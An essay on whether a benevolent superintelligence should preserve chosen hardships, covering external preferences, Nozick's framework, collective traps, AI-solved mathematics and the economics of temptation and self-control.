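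Sen concluded that respect for individual liberty can conflict with the principle that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) argues that the conflict disappears if people can trade their rights away. Ana and Ben could then agree to swap. Someone would have to enforce the agreement, since Ana would gain 6 by going to the mountain anyway and Ben would gain 7 by taking the cure. The agreement would also be sad, and most people would probably prefer that Ana and Ben leave each other's choices alone.

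### Whether to count wishes about other people

So everyone accepts the settlement only if nobody has external preferences or everyone agrees to discount them. If the superintelligence gives Ana's disapproval no weight, it counts her life at 10 under free choice, and the original argument holds again.

Mill favored discounting. He saw "no parity" between a person's feeling for their own opinion and the feeling of someone offended by it, just as he saw none between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. The comparison assumes what Mill needs to show. We side with the owner because we already accept that the purse is his, but Ana disputes that Ben's ease is a matter for Ben alone.

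A stronger argument is that weak preferences can add up when many people hold them. Chang discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a small minority lives among a majority so prejudiced that they hate even knowing the minority is there. If the majority's discomfort counts, driving the minority out is justified as long as the majority is large enough. The philosopher R. M. Hare answered that such cases are too unrealistic to test a moral theory, because nobody's hatred is that intense. Chang replies that mild hatred would do if enough people felt it. The third striver in the example had the same effect on Ben without being prejudiced.

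Chang concludes that a theory of this kind should ignore external preferences, because counting them at a reduced rate would only raise the number of people required. If Ana's loss counted for a tenth of its size, it would take 24 strivers rather than three to outweigh Ben's cure, which isn't much protection in a world of billions.

Strivers need the protection too. Challenge adds 6 to Ana's life. If other people's worry counted, seven strangers who each lose 1 by worrying about her would outweigh that gain, and they could have her taken off the mountain. She can't reasonably ask the superintelligence to ignore their worry while it counts her views on Ben.

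Dworkin called it double counting to include external preferences, as in the example of the swimming pool. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that ignoring them is a kind of undercounting, which fails to treat the people who hold them as equals. Chang sides with Hart on this narrow point, arguing that including them looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that the admirers' wishes shouldn't count. Dworkin later wrote that he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarize his argument, not to make it.

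Dworkin's fuller argument is that a theory giving everyone's wishes equal weight can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that some people's wishes count for less. This is persuasive about Nazis, but it doesn't obviously apply to Ana, who may think that Ben matters as much as she does and that hardship would be good for him. Chang's appeal to preference autonomy, the principle that what is good for a person depends ultimately on that person's own preferences, fits her case better. Under this principle, Ana may act on her ideals in her own life but may not impose them on Ben.

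But ignoring every external preference would mean ignoring kind ones too. The economist John Harsanyi at first excluded moral preferences and antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice, but counted people's concern for family and friends. That rule would count a mother's wish to see her son cured, but probably not Ana's disapproval, which rests on a moral belief that people should earn their comforts. According to Chang, Harsanyi later decided to exclude all external preferences, including kind ones. One reason for doing so is that a policy that counted affection would favor people with many friends.

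Chang thinks Dworkin went too far by also ignoring some wishes about people's own lives because they rest on views about others, such as an ascetic's wish to have less so that others can have more. Taken strictly, this would give a planner a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, because the satisfaction they get from it wouldn't count. Chang would count a person's moral views only where they shape that person's own conduct. Clara's wish to spend her days treating the sick would then count in decisions about her work, but not as a reason to keep anyone sick.

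This seems to me the right place to draw the line, but no rule about counting can stop Ana from feeling the loss. Her life is worth 7 to her, whatever number the superintelligence records, and a benevolent superintelligence would want to do something about the missing 3.

Ana could live somewhere else. Nozick holds that merely knowing about nonconformists is not a harm, even if the knowledge "rankles", but that people in a small community can't avoid being confronted with behavior they dislike. He therefore lets small communities make rules that a nation may not. If it bothers Ana to watch Ben take the easy way, she can move to an island of strivers and get most of her 3 points back, but moving won't help if it bothers her that anyone anywhere takes the easy way.

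Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian, roughly as follows. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who like it, missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to join, and imperialistic utopians would force them to. The first two can support the framework. Nozick remarks that it is hard to please the third kind, "those who will be dissatisfied unless not everybody is satisfied."

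### The drift towards ease

People may drift towards the easy islands even if nobody forces them to. Leaving a hard village for an easy one takes a moment, and people will be most tempted when the harvest has failed or a child is ill. Going back means giving up comfort and relearning how to plow. Free exit therefore favors the places that are easiest to move to, which may not be the places people would prefer on an ordinary day.

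Suppose that each year 5% of the people on hard islands leave for easy ones and 1% of the people on easy islands go back. In the long run, only a sixth of everyone will live on hard islands, however many started there. These rates are invented, but most people will end up on easy islands whenever the rate of leaving hard islands is higher than the rate of returning. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader makes a related point about Nozick: people may stay in a community because moving is too great a burden, rather than because they think it is the best one available, so a community that keeps its members isn't necessarily a utopia. Bader has the ordinary burdens of moving in mind, but the effort of returning to a hard life would be one too.

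Nozick replies that an existential utopian doesn't need a majority. A sixth of humanity is well over a billion people, more than enough for a village. He also notes that people remember failed communities and can try them again when conditions change, whereas a mutation eliminated by natural selection doesn't easily return. An island that empties after a famine might fill up again a generation later.

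A village can also make the easy option less convenient. Nozick argues that a community need not let its members opt out of its rules while they stay. A kibbutz may insist that everyone shares equally, even if it could easily make exceptions. Similarly, a village of strivers may ban the superintelligence's help inside its borders, so a tired farmer would have to leave the village to order dinner from it.

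Members can add other terms to the agreement they sign when they join. The village might require notice before they leave, or ask them to repay what it spent on training them. Nozick opposes waiting periods that the wider society imposes for people's own good, but he lets people contract into almost any restriction, including, notoriously, slavery. The agreement can also protect members from changes in the village. If Ana joins for the hardship and her neighbors later vote to bring in the machines, they would owe her compensation, which she could spend on moving somewhere harder.

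Children do not choose the community they grow up in. Nozick says that someone must make sure they learn about other communities, and admits that their parents may object. A village of strivers would have good reason to worry, since a teenager who has been cold every winter may be easily persuaded to leave.

The terms that make it hard for adults to leave create a different problem. Nozick's filter lets people leave communities they don't like, so their staying is some evidence that a community suits them. The more a village charges them for leaving, the weaker that evidence becomes. A superintelligence checking on Ana after ten winters would have to find out whether she had stayed because she loved the life or because she couldn't afford the exit fee.

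## Problems that cannot be settled person by person

One person's choice often changes what is left for others to choose. A village of strivers can ban the superintelligence's help inside its borders, but it can't keep a problem unsolved once somebody outside has solved it. If Ben gets a cure, nobody else can work on finding one for his disease, and if half of a climbing party goes home, the other half faces a different climb. These effects don't depend on anyone minding how others live, so a rule that ignores external preferences doesn't remove them.

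### Cures and the wish to be needed

Suppose a researcher, Dev, has spent fifteen years looking for a cure for Ben's disease. The opt-in arrangement lets Dev refuse all help with his research. But if Ben asks for a cure and the superintelligence supplies one, nobody can be the first to find it anymore. Dev can still work through the biology by himself, as people still work through old chess problems, but he would be studying an illness that nobody has.

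A commenter on *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* distinguishes problems people tackle to get the solution from problems they tackle for the sake of working on them. We can call these solution-valued and process-valued. Cancer is solution-valued. The commenter guesses that most medical researchers are partly motivated by taking part in the search, but thinks no sane person would refuse to push a button that eliminated cancer forever. A crossword is process-valued, since hardly anyone wants a button that fills in the squares. The commenter would have a superintelligence quickly solve every solution-valued problem above some threshold of importance and leave the process-valued ones for people.

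This division would settle much of the dispute if each problem were of only one kind. But the commenter suspects that problems people value for the process of solving them often matter partly because of their solutions. A theoretical problem can be far more absorbing when all of civilization is at stake than when it is a trivial puzzle. Dev would probably never have spent fifteen years on a disease that harmed no one.

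Suppose Dev's work is worth 3 points to him as a puzzle and another 6 because people need the answer. If a cure is found, Dev loses the 6 points and Ben gains the 7 that relief was worth to him in the earlier example. With 10,000 researchers like Dev and a million patients like Ben, the researchers lose 60,000 points and the patients gain 7 million. The researchers' loss could be larger only if they outnumbered the patients.

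So Dev has no good case for keeping the disease going. But he has lost something he valued, and no setting he chose for himself could have saved it.

One reply, from the commenter who divided the problems, is to offer immersive simulations of the search for a cancer cure, or large puzzles like escape rooms in which no one's life is at risk. If Dev knows he is in a simulation, he also knows that nobody is waiting for his results, so the work lacks the importance he wanted. If he first has the superintelligence edit his memory, he gets the urgency back by believing something false. If the simulated patients can suffer, someone has made them ill for Dev's benefit, and if they can't, he is saving nobody. Simulations would probably suit people who mainly want the excitement of an emergency. As long as the patients feel nothing, the simulations affect outsiders little, although Dev's family may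 miss him during the ten years he spends in one.

Bostrom's manufactured purposes are meant to make the need real. In the scheme mentioned earlier, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Alexander explains in *Book Review* that people who couldn't keep such a pledge by ordinary means could alter their brains to make themselves sad. The climber would then be preventing real unhappiness.

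Whether this is worth doing depends on the climber's chance of success. Suppose the purpose is worth 4 to the climber, providing it is worth 2 to the person who pledged, and sadness after a failure is worth −10 to that person. If the climber succeeds seven times in ten, the sadness averages −3, so the pair gain 3 overall, although the person who pledged loses 1. Below a 40% chance of success, the pair lose overall too. That would rule out some of the harder climbs, which are the ones strivers tend to admire.

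The scheme is also flawed because a climber who cares about the other person could help much more easily by talking them out of the pledge than by climbing Everest. The superintelligence could also lift the sadness as soon as the sad person asked, so the need lasts only as long as that person refuses relief. When a climb fails, people who agreed to nothing suffer too, such as children who now live with a parent who has arranged to be miserable. Two adults who both like the game might benefit from it, but Clara wants to meet a need that nobody invented for her.

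Some needs can be met only by a particular person, and these survive a superintelligence quite well. Alexander reports that the best Bostrom can offer people who won't accept an invented purpose is ritual and remembrance. A robot can't fast for them on Yom Kippur, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfill her hope that they will remember her. Much of ordinary life involves similar needs. Clara's brother wants Clara at his wedding, and would not accept a wittier guest in her place. Such needs don't burden outsiders, and meeting them may be the best option for people who want to be needed. But this wouldn't give Clara back her medical practice, and a person without family, friends or faith might have few such needs to meet.

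### Discoveries

A theorem is a harder case than a disease, because usually nobody suffers while it stays unproved. The patients' suffering was a strong argument against Dev, but that argument mostly doesn't apply when Ana asks for her theorem to stay open.

Mathematicians had this argument in public in 2026. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports their argument that mathematics also exists to advance the "conceptual understanding and insight" of the people who do it, and that mass-produced proofs endanger this human culture. In the terms used above, they were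 saying that mathematics is largely process-valued. One of the medalists, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) reports that the declaration had over 7,000 signatures within a week.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by a group of mathematicians advising on AI, draws on more than 600 survey replies and makes two requests of AI companies that may seem to conflict. It asks them to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It also asks any company that does produce significant results to release them as soon as possible, and to help pay for the work of understanding them without directing that work.

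A week later, OpenAI released many results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 major open problems that OpenAI had given its model. The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. One result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said it would have been "an instant Fields Medal" if a human had done it (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026).

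The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September by concerned mathematicians, was furious. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote in *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It denied that the release advanced the subject, called it a demonstration of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

Yet the advisory group asked OpenAI to release a proof it had already found, and neither the group nor the association asked it to hide one. OpenAI had delayed the release until it had a computer-checked version. On October 27, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted the group's request, in which the group wrote that this version was now complete, so there was "no scientific reason" to wait any longer.

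The two requests make sense together, because once a company has solved a problem in private, nobody else can be the first to solve it or learn from the answer. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a small case of this. He announced a result in a set of slides without writing out a proper proof, hoping that a bright young mathematician would pick it up. He now thinks that by claiming the result he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up."

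Other mathematicians were less troubled. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, told the medalists that their objections "will not age well", because what counts as understanding has changed many times before. He added that interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians, as it sometimes does with human proofs. Human experts had already unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Some mathematicians simply want the answers. Physics World quotes a speaker named He, who badly wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and was willing for human mathematicians to "become priests to oracles" to get one.

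Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, offers strivers some comfort, though more about understanding than about discovery. He argues that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematical work, and that its real product is human understanding. If so, a machine that publishes a proof leaves most of the work undone. But a superintelligence could find a proof and also explain it. Ana could then understand her theorem perfectly without having discovered anything.

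To protect discovery, the superintelligence could restrict access to its answers. Under a mild rule, it would give a proof to anyone who asks, on condition that they don't tell people who would rather not know. This is a small burden, and it lets Ana prove the theorem unaided, but she may be the ten-thousandth person to know the proof. If she wants to be the first, a stricter rule is needed. The superintelligence has to refuse everyone else, including He, who might wait for the proof for the rest of his life.

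Strict sealing would do less practical harm than it might seem. An engineer who needs the theorem to design a bridge can ask the superintelligence for the design, and a reliable superintelligence will get it right without publishing the reason it works. Sealing would mostly harm people who are curious about the theorem. Their wish to know is about their own lives, while Ana's wish to be first is partly a wish that others not know something, so hers is the weaker claim when the two conflict.

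One compromise would be a reserve of problems that the superintelligence leaves alone. The October release left more than 90% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems untouched, so today's mathematicians won't run out soon, but a superintelligence could finish the list. People could invent new problems, but these would lack the importance of one that everyone has failed to solve for a century. People would also have to create the reserve before anyone solved the problems in it. Fraser, who spoke at the same event as He, warned that changes of this sort may happen by default, before people have considered whether they want them.

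### Challenges that need company

Some challenges are worth taking on only if enough other people take them on too. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied such choices in 1978. In his best-known example, each of a hundred people will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The first person needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person starts, and the rest follow one by one until all hundred are rioting. But if someone who needs two others replaces the person who needs one, only the first person riots, even though the rest of the crowd is the same.

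The same reasoning applies to people trying to keep something going. Suppose ten climbers set out to spend a month on a mountain without the superintelligence's help. The first would stay even if alone, the second only if at least one other stayed, the third only if at least two others did, and so on up to the tenth, who would stay only if all nine others did. While all ten are there, everyone has enough company to want to stay.

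Then the first climber has a terrible night and asks the superintelligence to take her home. The tenth climber, who needs nine companions, now has eight and goes home too. That leaves the ninth with seven companions when he needs eight, so he follows. The eighth leaves for the same reason, then the seventh, and so on until the second climber is alone and gives up. All ten have abandoned a challenge they wanted, though only the first had a bad night.

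How many climbers stay depends on who leaves first. If the tenth climber leaves, the other nine stay, but if the fourth leaves, only the first three stay. If each climber is equally likely to leave first, an average of 4.5 will remain. The group loses the most people when the most committed climber leaves, and nobody would have thought to worry about that person.

A large group also has more chances to start unraveling. If each climber has a 5% chance each week of a night bad enough to ask for help, a single climber would last four weeks without asking about 81% of the time, but all ten would do so only about 13% of the time. Ana can choose the hardest difficulty for herself and still lose her expedition on the first weekend.

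The model is fragile partly because it has no slack, which is easy to add. If the party recruits an eleventh climber who is content with nine companions, any one person can leave and the other ten will still have nine companions each. The climbers could also agree that anyone who goes home for a night may come back. If the first climber returns, the second has reason to return, then the third, and so on until all ten are back. These remedies place no burden on outsiders, though neither helps much if several people have a bad night in the same week.

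A community that takes on the difficulty together and makes one rule for everyone, as Nozick's framework allows, is even sturdier. The Amish, who live mostly in North America, are the best-known example. Members usually accept baptism in their late teens or early twenties and promise to follow the rules of their local church. The rules vary, but they commonly forbid owning a car or connecting a house to the public electricity grid. Because families don't decide about cars on their own, none has to wonder whether it is the last one nearby without a car.

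This works well. Donald Kraybill and other scholars of the Amish estimate that about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, even though they grow up within sight of an easier life. Amish families are also large, so the population has been doubling roughly every twenty years. If families had only enough children to replace the parents, a community that kept 85% of each generation would shrink to 44% of its size after five generations.

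The Amish avoid cars to protect their faith and their ties to one another, and the hardship is mostly a side effect, so we should be careful about applying their example to strivers. A village of people who shared only a taste for difficulty might keep far fewer of its children.

Some of the burden falls on people who leave. Many Amish churches shun members who leave after baptism, so a person who goes may lose most of their family, and relatives who left earlier lose someone too. Amish farming and horse-drawn travel burden outsiders little, but a difficulty that spreads would burden them more. If Clara's village refuses the superintelligence's vaccine so that its people can go on needing her, the infection can reach a baby in the next valley whose parents wanted no part in the experiment. The villagers can keep cold winters and heavy plowing to themselves, but to keep an infectious disease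 from spreading they would have to isolate themselves completely or accept the vaccine.

### Rivals who accept help

Competitors face a worse version of the climbers' problem, because help given to a rival directly harms them. If Ana races unaided against someone the superintelligence has rebuilt, she will lose. Alexander imagines athletes in robot bodies, where the richest competitor buys the best body and wins. He doubts that anyone could then say what counts as an unfair advantage, and suspects that most sporting talent would consist of arguing cleverly about the rules.

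The usual answer is to make rules anyway, and rules work well for athletes. Sports already ban aids that are legal elsewhere, and a reliable superintelligence could detect a banned implant or a whispered hint at once. Alexander expects that fair sport would need "some kind of Luddite surveillance state", which is a real drawback, but the surveillance could be limited to people who enter the race. Anyone who finds the checks intrusive can run in another league without them.

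Leagues that agree not to use the superintelligence work less well when other people need what their members do. Spectators want a good race and don't care how soon anyone finishes, so runners who agree not to use help have made a sport. But patients want to recover, and a league of surgeons who operate without the superintelligence would give them a worse chance. If all the bakers in a town agreed not to use it, their agreement would be closer to a cartel than a sport, because their customers would get worse bread.

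Competition can also push people into accepting help they would rather nobody had. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They call a product a trap for people who use it because others do but would be better off if it didn't exist. Anyone can delete Instagram, so each user already has the kind of individual choice that the opt-in arrangement promises.

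The experiment involved more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. Next, they asked the same question but told students to assume that all the other participants at their university would also be offered payment to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to receive, to have every participant at their university deactivate, including themselves. To discourage careless answers, the researchers told students that their answers could decide whether they received a real offer. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages.

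| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The researchers invite the others to quit too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The same student could therefore consistently demand $55 to give up TikTok alone and pay $24 to have it removed from the whole campus. If we count a campus without TikTok as zero, the average user is at minus $24 when everyone uses it. Quitting alone would leave that user another $55 worse off, at minus $79. An individual setting offers only these two options, both worse than a campus without TikTok, and staying on the app is the better of them.

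The researchers asked people who wished the app didn't exist why they still used it. Most often it was fear of missing out, which 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users in this group gave as their main reason. The students didn't dislike their phones in general, since only 5% said they would prefer a world without map apps. People who had opted out of social media suffered too. Of those who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid something to have the others stop using it for four weeks.

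Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on the app's presence, but only 46% of Instagram users did, so a campus-wide ban on Instagram would have taken away something most of its users valued. Many students also declined to take part. In the 2023 working paper version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey were willing to give their account names. The trap may also be weaker for older people than for the students surveyed, whose friends are mostly on the same campus and the same apps.

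Still, the mechanism seems likely to apply to help from a superintelligence. The working paper also reports that 91% of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year rather than every year. Mathematicians or lawyers could easily feel the same about each improvement in the help available to them and their rivals, yet still use it every time.

A superintelligence could offer students a way out they don't have now by letting people choose conditionally. Ana might say that she will do without help if at least nine of her ten closest rivals do, and her rivals could state their own conditions in private. The superintelligence would look for a group whose conditions all held at once and start the arrangement for everyone in it on the same day, so nobody would have to go first. This would work for a real trap, since everyone in the group prefers the result, and it would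 also help climbers find companions. It can't help Ana against a rival who actually wants the help, and if others rely on the group's work, it brings back the problem with the bakers.

### Parents and other people's children

Parents already adjust the difficulty of their children's lives. They let a child struggle with her shoelaces but grab her when she runs toward a road. The commenter who wanted a superintelligence to think like a game developer made this comparison with parents, writing that children expect their families to provide a safe world in which people still feel they have fought for their achievements.

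With a superintelligence available, one family's choices would put pressure on others. Alexander imagines people who want an athletic child learning exactly whom to marry for the right genes. A child whose parents didn't do this would have about as much chance in sports as a cyclist who rode the Tour de France without steroids. The same could happen with schoolwork. If every other child in the class has a superintelligent tutor at home, parents who believe in unaided effort must either get their daughter one too or watch her fall behind. They are in much the same position as the students on Instagram, except that their daughter would be the one to miss out.

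A school can deal with some of this through a rule like those in sport, banning the tutor from exams or from the whole building. If the parents who choose the school agree on the rule, each can refuse the tutor without singling out their own child. The burden falls on the pupils, who didn't choose the school. A child who finds reading very hard, but might have managed it easily with the tutor's help, will care little that the rule was fair to everybody.

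It would help whoever decides for people who can't decide for themselves to know which difficulties those people could make up for later. Amish children usually finish school at about 14, so those who leave the community start adult life at a disadvantage. A superintelligence could shrink that disadvantage by teaching a 20-year-old what she had missed in far less time than school would have taken. She could then make up for most of the effects of a childhood spent doing algebra without help and sleeping in cold bedrooms. But if an untreated infection had destroyed her hearing, she couldn't make up for that unless the superintelligence could restore it, and even then she would have lost years of hearing.

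Many of the worst harms of a hard childhood are permanent, so this test seems to favor easy ones, but an easy childhood can't be undone either. Someone who grew up in comfort can move at 20 to a village where life is hard and learn to plow, but she can't go back and grow up there, and the villagers who did may always regard her as a visitor.

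## Whether an unused easy option spoils a chosen challenge

If Ana climbs alone, she can avoid most of the problems that other people cause. A companion's bad night can't end her expedition, and she has no rivals to keep up with. But at every step she will know that the superintelligence would take her home if she asked. In his December 2008 essay *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky worries that knowing this harms even someone who never asks.

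Yudkowsky describes a computer game in which a long, difficult path leads to the goal of each level. A corridor beside the path bypasses all the enemies and gives the player every item and all the experience they would have earned by fighting. The player paid for the fight and refuses to use the corridor, but can always see it out of the corner of their eye. Yudkowsky suspects that this would make the game less fun. He also imagines a Devil who ruins someone's life by following them around and offering wishes that they always turn down.

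Yudkowsky argues that an option can harm people even if nobody takes it. A perfectly rational agent could ignore an offer of something worse than what it was already doing, but he doesn't think people can simply do the same. Even computers with limited time have to spend some of it examining each option. He points out that anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in one line if the only legal move were the winning one.

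Players of real games partly support him. One reader of the essay plays the fantasy game Skyrim on a hard setting, although the game lets players change the difficulty at any time. The reader is tempted to lower it after every tough battle, but still finds the hard setting more satisfying overall. Another reader mentions Deus Ex: Human Revolution, in which ventilation shafts lead around almost every obstacle. Players find this frustrating even though they don't have to use the shafts.

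Whether the easy option is part of the game may matter. Skyrim's difficulty menu is outside the story, so a player who opens it knows they are changing the challenge. The shafts in Deus Ex are part of the building, and sneaking through them is a legitimate way to play, so a player who wants a fight has to make and enforce their own rule against using them. A superintelligence's help would be like the menu for a chess player, because chess already has a rule against advice, but more like the shafts for someone trying to run a farm, which has no such rule.

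The corridor could spoil a game in three ways, any of which could happen without the others. A player may be tempted to take it, and resisting temptation is unpleasant. The fight may lose its stakes, since a player who is losing can always walk around the enemy. And because fighting is now a choice, a player who keeps fighting may feel obliged to justify it.

### What it costs to resist

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give a way to calculate the cost of temptation. Their example is a woman who, in the morning, wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger by noon. She would rather go to a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish than to one that serves both, even if she would order the same thing in either. In standard economic theory a menu is as good as the best thing on it, so her preference makes no sense. Gul and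 Pesendorfer instead give a menu A the value

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here u is how good an option is for her when it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is when she has to choose. She picks the option with the highest total of u and v, which is a compromise between her judgment and her craving. If a more tempting option was available, its presence makes her worse off by the difference in v between that option and the one she picked.

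Suppose Ana's climb has a considered value of 10 and a temptation of 1, while going home has a considered value of 4 and a temptation of 5. If she can only climb, the formula gives (10 + 1) − 1 = 10. If she can only go home, it gives (4 + 5) − 5 = 4. If she can do either, she still climbs, because 11 is more than 9, but the result is now 11 − 5 = 6, which is 4 less than when she could only climb.

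| What Ana can do | Highest u + v | Highest v | What she does | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 11 | 1 | Climbs | 10 |
| Go home | 9 | 5 | Goes home | 4 |
| Climb or go home | 11 | 5 | Climbs | 6 |
| Climb or go home, when home tempts her at 8 | 12 | 8 | Goes home | 4 |
| Climb, climb with a little advice, or go home | 12 | 5 | Takes the advice | 7 |

In the fourth row, cold and exhaustion have raised the temptation of home to 8, so she gives in. A superintelligence could predict this, and Yudkowsky asks whether it is benevolent to offer people choices they are sure to get wrong.

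If home tempts Ana no more than the mountain does, the offer does her no harm. Above that level, each extra point of temptation lowers the value of her day by a point, until the temptation reaches 7 and climbing is worth no more to her than leaving. At 6.9 she still reaches the summit, but the day is worth only 4.1, so counting how many people finish their challenges would be a poor way to find out whether the easy option had hurt them.

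The last row adds modest help, such as advice about the route, with a considered value of 8 and a temptation of 4. Ana takes it and ends up with 7, one point more than she would get if her only options were climbing unaided and going home. Someone who can't stop thinking about the full solution may be better off settling for a hint.

Only the most tempting option counts in this model. Gul and Pesendorfer deliberately leave out cases where temptations add up and cases where chance decides which temptation a person will feel. Chance surely matters on a mountain, where nine easy days can precede a dreadful one. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, study people who don't know in advance what will tempt them, and find an unexpected connection between models of costly self-control and models of random self-indulgence. Suppose Ana feels no temptation on one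 day in three and gives in without a struggle on the other two. Her average is (10 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 6, the same as if she struggled against temptation and climbed every day. So we can't tell from the value of 6 she places on having both options whether she will usually reach the top or usually go home.

Older economic models assumed that a person's preferences changed between morning and lunch, so taking away the hamburger helped the morning self and hurt the lunch self. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day and is better off without the hamburger. If Ana is like her, nobody has to choose between Ana's earlier and later preferences.

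### The cookie experiment

An assumption of the model is that resisting temptation leaves people worse off. Yudkowsky supported this with an experiment he half remembered, in which people who refused a cookie did worse on mental tests afterwards than people who ate one or were never offered one. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues had published a similar experiment in 1998. They sat hungry students in front of freshly baked chocolate cookies and told some of them to eat only radishes. These students gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for students who ate the chocolate and about 21 for students who saw no food. Baumeister called the effect ego depletion and argued that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy.

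Later studies had trouble reproducing the effect. In 2016, a team of 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and did not find it. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, blamed the task the laboratories used. In Baumeister's version, people get used to crossing out every "e" in a text, then have to break that habit to follow more complicated rules. The replication used the complicated rules without first building the habit, so it may not have tired anyone's self-control.

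A second attempt, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), involved 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. The average difference between the groups was 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The difference was statistically significant, at 0.08, only when the researchers included participants whom their own rules excluded. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that this study doesn't settle the matter either.

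The effect reappeared when researchers made people work harder. For *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang and colleagues gave participants a demanding visual task for 30 to 40 minutes before testing their self-control. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the difference was 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations. That raises the earlier figure of 52 times in 100 to about 59. Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, says this should end the argument. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht is less impressed, and says the new task looks more like the usual laboratory method for tiring people.

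Long, hard effort therefore probably weakens self-control somewhat, but turning down one cookie probably doesn't. If so, a passing thought of home at breakfast won't make Ana climb any worse. After ten hours on the rock, when she is also colder, she may find the same thought harder to dismiss.

None of these studies measured how unpleasant it is to resist temptation, which Gul and Pesendorfer call the cost of self-control. They measured how well people did on a later task, and someone could hate sitting beside the cookies and still do well on the puzzle. The failed replications therefore weaken Yudkowsky's evidence, but they do less to undermine his claim.

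### What the easy option cannot give

A striver can reply that the easy option would not give her what she wants. If Ana asks the superintelligence to put her on the summit, she will see the view without having climbed the mountain, much like Bradford's helicopter passenger. She can still fail, because calling for help is a way of failing. On this account, the offer barely changes the stakes of her challenge.

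Chess supports the view that an unused easy option doesn't spoil a chosen challenge. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a chess program on a phone can now beat any human. Yet people still play, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. An online player in a difficult position could look up the best move in seconds, but most players don't want to win that way.

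Some people do cheat, though, and Chess.com closes thousands of accounts for it every month. Cheating brings a higher rating and perhaps some admiration, and people want both. The striver's reply assumes that she cares only about the achievement, but few people do. The reply also does little about temptation, because when Ana is coldest she longs for a hot bath rather than an unearned summit, and the superintelligence can give her a real bath.

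Everest has also kept its appeal despite an easier way up. Thousands of people have climbed it since May 2005, when the French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because rescue flights rarely go much above the lower camps. Climbers in trouble near the top, the most dangerous part of the mountain, normally have no easy way out.

Military selection courses come closer to Yudkowsky's game. Trainees for the US Navy SEALs can quit at any time by ringing a brass bell, and most drop out. William McRaven, a retired admiral who passed the course, said in a 2014 speech at the University of Texas that the bell hangs in the middle of the compound, where every trainee can see it, and that anyone who rings it no longer has to face the freezing swims and early mornings.

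Being able to ring the bell and leave doesn't seem to spoil the course. If nobody could leave, finishing would show much less about the people who finished. Bradford's theory helps explain this, since turning down a warm bed exercises the will, and a harder achievement exercises it more. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly reports that choices are most enjoyable when most of the options are bad, because picking the right one is rewarding.

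In the example, resisting the easy option lowers Ana's total by 4 points, so having that option would leave her no worse off if refusing it raised the considered value of her climb from 10 to 14. This is a large increase, but some SEALs might report one that large from having the bell there to refuse. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can't represent such an increase, because in it the considered value of an option stays the same whatever else is on the menu.

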